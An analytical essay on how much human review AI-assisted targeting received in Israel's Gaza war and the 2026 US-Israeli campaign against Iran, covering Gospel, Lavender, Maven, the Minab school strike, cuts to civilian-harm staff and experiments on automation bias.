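Some senior officers had worried about the quality of intelligence for years before the war. They criticized Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch that developed Gospel, and Yossi Sariel, its commander from 2021. According to The Washington Post, an internal audit found that some of the unit's tools for processing Arabic did not recognize important slang. Another audit found software less accurate than a human officer would have been. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not show which conclusions came from an algorithm and which came from people. A former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report always knew the difference.

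This matters for review because a commander who doesn't know that a finding came from software has no reason to ask the questions needed to check software output. This also weakens the military's assurance that experienced people vouch for each target.

The same unit had meanwhile reduced the number of people best placed to check. Three people told the Post that the unit had cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60 per cent of the unit, twice their share a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in a 2021 book, published under a pen name, that within five years AI could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages.

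In his book, as quoted by +972 Magazine, Sariel wrote that the technology would remove a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in "decision-making to approve the targets". He also wrote that people would still decide whether to attack. But Sariel, who championed Gospel, counted approval among the delays it should shorten, whereas supporters of decision-support systems say that faster preparation leaves more time for approval.

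### How software counted the people at home

Before bombing a house, the staff had to estimate how many civilians were in it. Kingsley's account of how they did this rests on 17 soldiers and officials. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war, and officers then assumed that a given building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings:

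people in the building ≈ residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remain

In an example from Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a house for ten people would count as having five in it if half the neighbourhood seemed to have left.

The formula fails when people who flee one house crowd into another. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had since left. If a fifth of its residents remained, a figure invented here for illustration, the formula would have given about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 of them died. The phone network had gone down across Gaza several hours before the strike, so a manual search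 for the residents' phones might have found nobody.

A soldier described a version with traffic-light colours to The Washington Post. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, and the program showed green when it estimated a building's occupancy at 25 per cent or less. A commander could then decide whether to bomb. The soldier objected that the program did not account for dead batteries or children without phones. Another problem is that green could mean very different numbers of people. At 25 per cent, a house for eight would hold two people and a tower for 200 would hold 50.

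Sources differ on how far drones corrected these estimates. Two people told the Post that software counted people in drone footage as well as counting phones. But according to internal assessments that the New York Times saw, air force analysts urged colleagues throughout November and December 2023 to use drones more to check for civilians, and little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. One explanation for the early weeks, from an Israeli legal official in The Jerusalem Post, is that the military had moved many of its surveillance assets to other fronts and to southern Israel to fight the invaders. Just Security replies that surveillance drones cover all of Gaza around the clock and that the army can view any building there within minutes.

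Officers sometimes used slower methods, hacking a target's phone to hear who was with him or trying to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for such work, especially with low-ranking militants. Yet spending an hour on each of 429 targets a day would take 36 people working 12-hour shifts, and spending two hours would take 72. Few soldiers may have had the necessary skills, and many targets were not homes. But hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for new targets at the time, so the shortage was partly due to how the army assigned its officers.

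Eight officers also said that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer for Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers last checked his location. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. Fast software makes it easy to repeat an estimate just before a strike, but the air force did not always recheck as it was supposed to.

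The New York Times investigation, published in December 2024, gave several reasons to doubt the accuracy of the model's estimates. American special operations officers had warned their Israeli counterparts from November 2023 that the model led to disastrously wrong assessments. The Israeli military also rarely counted the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews, so its officers had almost no means of finding out how accurate the model was. In July 2024, Sylvia had written for RUSI that, given the sophistication of Israeli intelligence, there was no reason to doubt the accuracy of estimates that models produced.

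The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. It did not answer the New York Times's questions about the model. Just Security expects the military to argue that a rough estimate was better than none in the first weeks. That may well be true of those weeks, but it supports using the estimate only as a stopgap, and officers used it routinely.

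### Who could approve a strike, and at what cost

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, Israel's military leadership issued an order that changed the rules for approving strikes. Kingsley reports that it let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking militants and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. From 7 October, mid-ranking officers needed a senior commander's approval only when the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic.

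Each change removed some review without making any review faster. A limit of 20 means that a strike expected to kill 12 people no longer goes to a general, who might have asked whether it could wait until the family was out. Letting mid-ranking officers decide also removes review by a second person who has not worked on the case. Two of Abraham's sources also described a limit for strikes on junior militants, which one gave as 15 and the other as 20, and said that officers applied it without weighing each case. B. said that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. The military says that its staff assess every strike individually.

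A second order, on the evening of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Schmitt, who has defended the legality of Gospel and Lavender, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the limit as a quota. Two days later, the leadership removed the limit, which was much like the ceiling on civilian deaths that Shay had proposed for drones.

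Israel's two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, show how much the practice had changed. In August 2014, officers phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, a jet bombed without warning the house where he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 members of his family. The order of 7 October had made warning shots optional. The military confirmed that it was aiming at a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no details.

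The leadership later tightened the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and said that its forces had consistently followed the law in a war without precedent.

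### How many lawyers there were, and what they saw

John Merriam, a US Army lawyer who studied Israeli targeting on a visit with Schmitt in 2015, writes in Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023) that before the war, the Israeli military's International Law Department reviewed every planned target. Five people told The Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the military's stock of targets. Targets from that stock had therefore passed a legal check, though perhaps an old one. The New York Times reports that the air force used up much of the stock within days.

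The military added lawyers. According to The Jerusalem Post, the branch that advises on operations had about three dozen full-time legal advisers and more than 100 reservists during the war, and it posted some of them to division headquarters, closer to the fighting than before. The newspaper later reported that they were essentially in position by 11.30 a.m. on 7 October, before most Israeli troops had reached the area around Gaza.

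In *Expedient or Reckless*, the war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott estimated how long lawyers could have spent on each target. Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott started from Mimran's estimate that at most 50 lawyers worked for the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other duties and lawyers who had not yet arrived, he guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. That gives about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which Elliott thought too little for diligent review.

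The result depends heavily on the inputs. With the army's other count, 2,687 targets in five days, the rate falls to 22 an hour and each target gets 27 minutes. If half of the 136 or more lawyers reported by the Jerusalem Post had been on duty at any one time and worked only on targets, each target could have had nearly two hours even at Elliott's rate. But the lawyers also advised on moving more than a million civilians, on rules of engagement for up to 50,000 ground troops and on mass arrests, and the war had several fronts. The real average for Gaza was therefore probably well below two hours, and these figures can't show whether it was closer to 20 minutes or to an hour.

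An average is also uninformative if lawyers examined only some strikes. The Jerusalem Post writes that commanders received the legal advice "they had asked for", which doesn't establish how often they asked. Abraham's source A., who served in a targeting room, said that the international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so high a level of civilian harm. If A. is right, lawyers may have reviewed the limit of 20 and not the individual strikes below it. RUSI notes that as the old stock of targets ran out, the army apparently turned to more strikes on newly found targets, for which there is less time to consult anyone. Nobody has published the share of strikes that a lawyer examined individually.

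Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected to Elliott's reasoning in a long comment beneath the article. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files and several times spotted a problem that would otherwise have killed civilians. He still wrote that legal review of every file is good practice when there is time, but that a large war may not leave time. He added that a commander whose staff know the law can decide without a lawyer. This is a fair account of what armies are allowed to do, but his experience also suggests that they lose a safeguard for civilians when lawyers see fewer files.

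### Whether software or policy set the pace

There is good evidence that Israel would have bombed Gaza very heavily without Gospel or Lavender. The order that loosened the rules came within hours of the attack, about two weeks before the army let officers rely on Lavender. The fastest bombing came in the first five days, when the air force was still using targets that staff had vetted before the war. Half of the targets it struck in those days were what the army called "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which can be found without an algorithm. On 9 October, the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

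The legal official who spoke to The Jerusalem Post gave the same explanation less bluntly. Earlier governments had wanted to stop rocket fire, but this one wanted to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force. A single tunnel shaft or anti-tank position that the army would once have ignored had therefore become worth attacking.

The pace also fell while the software remained in use. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024, according to records that the New York Times reviewed. Stricter rules and a wish to save ammunition explain this drop better than the tools do.

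But policy alone could not have kept the bombing going past the point where the air force used to run out of targets. On 2 November 2023, the military announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets, though Brumfiel found it unclear how many the system had generated. Some of the stockpiled targets bombed in the first few days also came from the targeting directorate, which used AI. A leadership that wants to kill every low-ranking member of Hamas also needs their names and addresses, and B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

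The two explanations are compatible. The leadership decided how much to bomb. Without the software, a shortage of targets would have forced the leadership to stop, slow down, or bomb on weaker evidence. One of Abraham's sources described adding targets in direct response to demand. When the number of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when targets came home. He later thought this had been a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

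In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) stands by the RUSI article's conclusion that Israel used AI systems to widen and speed up its targeting, though Sylvia still had no access to those systems. Sylvia adds that an army's operating procedures ultimately determine what such systems do, and that careful procedures could have made targeting more accurate.

Elliott thinks the official and anonymous accounts are compatible, because the military describes what the tools were designed to do and the soldiers describe how people used them in the first weeks. Elliott writes that Lavender's list of 37,000 people could have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each person. Instead, it became a way of validating targets. Cox considers this view far too trusting of unnamed sources, and thinks it just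 as reasonable to conclude from the facts that the army used technology to obey the law and reduce harm.

We can roughly estimate how long it would have taken to spend an hour reviewing each person on the list. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked 12 hours a day, they had 3,600 staff-hours a day and could have finished in a little over ten days. The centre had other work to do, but a quarter of the soldiers could have finished in about six weeks. An hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds, though much less than the old procedure took for a senior commander.

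## What is known of review during the 2026 Iran war

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside an Israeli one. In one respect it should have favoured careful review, because American planners had been collecting targets in Iran for decades and could have reviewed them long before they were under time pressure. In Gaza, by contrast, Israel went through much of its prepared target list within days.

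### How many targets, and how many were ready

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis for Newsweek, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 after a month. Other accounts use the first number for different things. Just Security writes that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. The Decoder, a news site about AI, writes that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000. Probably one number changed its meaning as reporters repeated it, so we can't use it to work out how many targets reviewers rejected. If all three accounts are literally true, the two countries struck about as many targets as the software suggested, and reviewers rejected almost none.

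Official counts are more reliable. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An Israeli official put Israel's total at 3,400. The American rate, about 460 a day, was slightly higher than Israel's in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza.

The 13,000 targets that Stanley reported to Congress may not all be separate places. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions. That is barely more than one bomb or missile per target, while Israel carried out nearly two strikes per target. Perhaps the Americans counted every point they aimed at as a separate target. If so, there were fewer than 13,000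 sites to review, and more time for each.

Nobody has published how many targets were ready before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, and each entry is assigned to an agency that must keep it up to date. The Post reports that planners added hundreds more in the last weeks before the attack. The Israeli military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If they spent 5,000 hours, all on the 8,900 targets they had struck by 11 March, each target got an average of about 34 minutes.

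The first day's targets must have come mostly from this prepared list, because no staff could find, review and strike 1,000 sites in one day. The tenfold increase is therefore not evidence of hurried review on 28 February. The bigger risk with an old list is that a site changes after it is approved. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the operation. The Pentagon was also sending in more analysts to vet targets as conditions changed. Reassigning analysts this way could turn saved time into closer review, but the Post doesn't say how many there were or whether they arrived before the first strikes.

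Axios, cited by O'Connor, reported that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The limit on targets seems to have mattered only after the first 13,000 strikes, although a finite list ought to favour careful review.

According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates, ranked them by importance and helped assess the damage afterwards. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, which it says works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* cites foreign reports that Israel again used Gospel and Lavender. It also reports the Israeli military's assurance that senior officers review each target individually.

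### What Cooper said about the saved time

In U.S. Central Command's 11 March video, *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Cooper said that "advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift through huge amounts of data and cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot, and when. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any particular system.

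Cooper didn't specify which processes now take seconds, and they may not include any part of review. He gave an assurance about who makes the final decisions, but not about how carefully they make them.

Cooper said the speed let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he again said that AI helped his command make decisions faster and that humans were always in the loop, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). In these remarks, he did not claim, as the Israeli military and the US delegation of 2018 had, that technology lets people concentrate on judgement. He presented the saved time as a military advantage over Iran, which suggests that commanders used at least some of it to strike sooner.

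That use of the time makes more sense for a mobile missile launcher than for a building. But Cooper was speaking about the whole campaign, and his staff may have treated the two kinds of target differently.

In the same testimony to Congress, Stanley also said that Maven and its companion platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. A lawyer has time to read a folder and ask for a newer photograph in a process that takes several hours, but not in one that takes several seconds. The two figures presumably cover different steps, and Stanley did not say which of them included legal review.

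Stanley also mentioned AI agents on the Pentagon's general AI platform that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" in place of printed manuals. They might answer routine questions and leave lawyers more time for hard cases, or they might lead staff officers to ask a lawyer less often. Stanley did not say that anyone used them to review strikes on Iran.

Commanders' review time is harder to increase. A former senior defence official told the Post that legal advisers review a nominated target and that a three-star commander usually approves it. If four such commanders shared 460 new targets a day and each spent six hours a day only on approvals, each target would get about three minutes of a commander's attention. The real average may have been much higher because commanders can approve many targets in advance, but software that prepares folders faster does not give commanders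 more time to review each target.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The bombing had begun about an hour earlier, and parents were hurrying to fetch their children. A father whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died in the attack told the Post that the first blast threw him backwards and two more followed within seconds.

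Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, and the New York Times reported an Iranian figure of at least 175. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. But Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The number 168 can't be both the total and the number of children, so either Livingstone or Cohen has probably misread it.

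The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall or fence was built between it and the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it gained its own entrances. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to the Post, Google Earth images from as early as 2017 show an outdoor play area.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several more times without updating the database.

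When the war began, the DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target. The New York Times reported on 11 March, citing people briefed on a preliminary military investigation, that officers at Central Command had used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. When such data is old, officers are supposed to check it against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

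The most damaging details came in July. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, recounts. Commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* specifies that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. (All these accounts go back to the same CNN reporting, so they don't corroborate one another.)

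So at least some people looked at the entry for the school over the years, and someone approved it. It is not known whether a lawyer examined it individually. Legal review might not have caught the mistake. A lawyer who received a folder describing a naval facility, in a war against Iran's navy, would have judged the target lawful and expected little civilian harm, because the folder didn't mention children. To catch the mistake, the lawyer would have had to ask how old the photograph was.

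### Bad data or too little checking

American officials told the New York Times that the error was probably a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before anyone used Maven for this war.

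Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, makes the fullest case for this reading in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He argues that the fault probably lay in old intelligence and the fog of war, and that analysts still verify intelligence, lawyers still review targets, and commanders still make the final decision. He writes that people validated this strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews, but he gives no source. If he is right, the human check took place and failed, which raises doubts about the checks on the other targets.

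Slow, manual targeting without AI doesn't prevent this kind of mistake either. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people. The CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

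Alternatively, people may have failed to verify the target because the operation was too fast and too large. The Post's sources suspected this in March, and CNN's sources later supported it. A person who knows the targeting process told the Post that the number of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said an army under pressure to find more targets needs checks that catch mistakes before they kill civilians.

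Old data explains how the school got onto the list, and CNN's account of the warnings, if accurate, explains why it stayed there. If commanders had been told that the data was bad, the errors in it can't by themselves excuse them.

Rechecking the targets would not have taken long. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare an old entry with recent images, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. The New York Times reports that the two agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands. Some cases would have taken much longer, and a delay might have lost the attackers the advantage of surprise or the chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, who died on the first day. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and commanders could also have delayed strikes only on the targets with the oldest data.

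There is no public evidence that AI selected the school. AI may still have mattered indirectly, since it helped the United States attack on a scale that required 1,000 verified folders on the first day. If Just Security's tenfold figure is right, a force without Maven might have handled about 100. The school could still have been among those 100, because the navy was a top priority for the American attack.

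The alerts may be the most important detail for the wider argument, because supporters say that software gives people better information while they can still act on it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform did this, and the people who could have waited went ahead. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA study of civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. He also repeated his 2022 complaint that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

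Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On this view, a mistake about data could breach the law even if AI played no part in it.

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Damage assessments normally have three stages, and analysts finished the first two within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA usually examines all the relevant intelligence, and that this was unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation had replaced that stage. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official said the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the investigators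 had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still striking Iran and could have used it.

The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the findings. O'Connor found that they were still unreleased in late November.

### Fewer people to protect civilians

For about a year before the war, the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who work on civilian harm. The Intercept's figures for the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence come from an unreleased Pentagon report, and its figures for Central Command's team come from Cooper.

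| Staff working on civilian harm | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |

The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reported further damage on 13 May. The committee that steered the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped funding instructors for "red teams", groups that challenge a plan from outside, partly to prevent staff from misidentifying targets. A red team might well have asked why a naval facility had a playground. The Army had also stopped funding a database of civilian harm that had been due to open in October 2025.

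The inspector general found that slow hiring and poor guidance had delayed the plan under the previous administration, before the cuts. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. Then senior officials proposed abolishing or shrinking the programme, and parts of the Pentagon stopped work on it without waiting for a decision. Military officials told the inspector general that losing the programme's staff and funding would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

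The Pentagon disputed some of this. Its policy chief said reviews of the centre and the policy were under way, and rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff wanted the report to say that the Pentagon's components continued to meet their legal requirements. At a House hearing on 15 May, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that it seemed the programme was "being gutted".

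While the centre was losing staff, it developed an AI assistant that helps military staff analyse where civilians are and what they depend on. In one Army exercise, the assistant cut the time an assessment took by 97 per cent. If it saved as much time in a real war, one person could produce about 33 assessments in the time that one used to take. Central Command's one remaining specialist could then, in theory, produce more than three times as many assessments as the old team of ten.

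But somebody has to judge whether each assessment is right and persuade a commander to act on it, and one person can't attend ten planning meetings at once. The assistant was a prototype, and The Intercept does not say that Central Command used it in Iran. A defence official said that a related tool within Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection", which may be true even though there are fewer people to use it.

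The strike on the school might have happened even if the centre had kept its old staff. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, said that what remains of it has almost no influence on operations. Another official thought that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Hürriyet Daily News reported that one former Pentagon official nevertheless called the strike a natural result of the Trump administration's changes.

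Cooper said in May that he knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties, and that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents that harmed civilians in Iran since the war began. Unless a command investigates such reports, it can't find out how often its reviewers were wrong.

Figures on military lawyers are less clear. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reports that the government used roughly 600 of them as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, writes of "dozens" moved to such jobs. The larger figure may cover everyone assigned over a longer period and the smaller only some of them, but neither article confirms this. We also don't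 know how many of these lawyers had been advising on targets. A lawyer who usually handles courts martial could spend six months as an immigration judge without affecting the review of strikes.

Experienced lawyers also left the top of the armed forces. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the senior legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is retiring nearly a year before his term ends (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). He gave personal reasons, but current and former senior officials described his exit as part of a worrying pattern. His departure became public in July, months after the first strikes, so it can't explain how lawyers reviewed those strikes.

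The evidence about the number of lawyers per target is weak, but the evidence about civilian-harm staff is much stronger. Before the war, the Pentagon adopted faster software and cut these staff by more than three quarters at the centre and by nine tenths at Central Command. It could instead have kept them and given them more time for each case.

### What Congress has been told

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list included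 nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the officials who run the system did not testify alongside its critics.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Two months later, Feldstein, a former State Department official who studies the subject, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. He expects mistakes to follow. He gave no review times, so his account is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

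Fecteau's essay is closer to the official position, though he shares part of the critics' concern. He thinks the danger is that people increasingly validate the software's logic instead of challenging it independently. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he was confident a human was in the loop during strikes. Few of the critics deny this, but they doubt that the human has enough time.

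In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and "making legal determinations", as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports. One House member has since proposed requiring a report on the subject.

The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on a target in Iran, how many proposals they rejected, how many lawyers took part, or how many targets were ready before the war. It isn't clear whether all of these figures are formally classified. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command had begun to restrict even basic information that the armed services used to share with one another, so some officers who could learn from the figures may not have them.

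It would also help to know how many of the first day's targets carried the same alert as the school. If only a handful did, commanders may have made a few bad exceptions in an otherwise careful review, but if several hundred did, they started the war with a target list that their own system had flagged for rechecking.

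## What experiments show about how people review AI suggestions

If the Pentagon published how long its reviewers spent on each target in Iran, we would still not know how well they used the time. Supporters of decision-support systems assume that people judge better with more time and better information. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving people suggestions, some of them wrong, and recording what they did. The results seem to conflict. Civilians in an American experiment usually dropped their own judgement when a robot gave a different answer, Australian trainee officers apparently ignored a computer's labels, and Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted a human officer. The results probably differ partly because only some of the tasks let people check a suggestion for themselves.

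### The same target from an officer and from software

Suppose a commander receives two versions of the folder on the rocket workshop, with the same photographs and estimate of ten casualties in the flats. An intelligence officer proposes the target in one version, and a decision-support system proposes it in the other. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The commander would show it by approving the software's version without looking at the photographs, in the belief that computers are usually right. Approving the officer's version but rejecting the software's would show algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion less than the same suggestion from a person.

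Both rejecting an automated system's correct output and relying on its errors can lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The opposite happened in 2003, when errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

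Aversion and automation bias can occur together, because only aversion involves a comparison with a person. Suppose a commander should reject 30 of every 100 folders, but rejects only 10 when they come from officers and 20 when they come from software. This commander trusts software less than people but still trusts it too much. An experiment that only compared the two sources would find aversion but miss the unsound software folders that the commander accepted.

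Lawyers and ethicists have worried mostly about automation bias. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, for example, examines how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. Shereshevsky objects that writers on the subject often assume automation bias without evidence from targeting, and overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high.

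### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Schneier posted on his blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assess intelligence about a target in simulated decisions, and the intelligence comes from AI for some and from human analysts for others, according to the project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or distrust it because of its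 limits and because nobody can hold it to account.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Shereshevsky gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which matters when software also increases the number of proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers approve 70 per cent of officers' proposals and 60 per cent of the software's. When they received 10 proposals a week from officers, they approved 7. If software now supplies 50, they approve 30. Their aversion to the software's proposals stops five strikes a week that they would have approved from officers, but the weekly total still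 more than quadruples. Shereshevsky considers the growing number of targets a more serious risk than anything the experiment tested.

It's also unclear whether the reluctance was a mistake. If two proposals rest on the same evidence, a reviewer who approves one and rejects the other is wrong about one of them, but approval rates can't show which. When expected civilian harm is high, the right answer depends on proportionality, and the legal experts and officers surveyed by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues were far from agreeing on that. Participants may have examined the software's proposals more carefully, or they may just as well have examined both kinds in the same way and felt less comfortable approving the software's.

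According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, participants also approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were men or held conservative views. If so, the decision depends partly on who the reviewer is, and more time with each target folder may do little to change that. The result also lends some support to the view of the Israeli officer B., who trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

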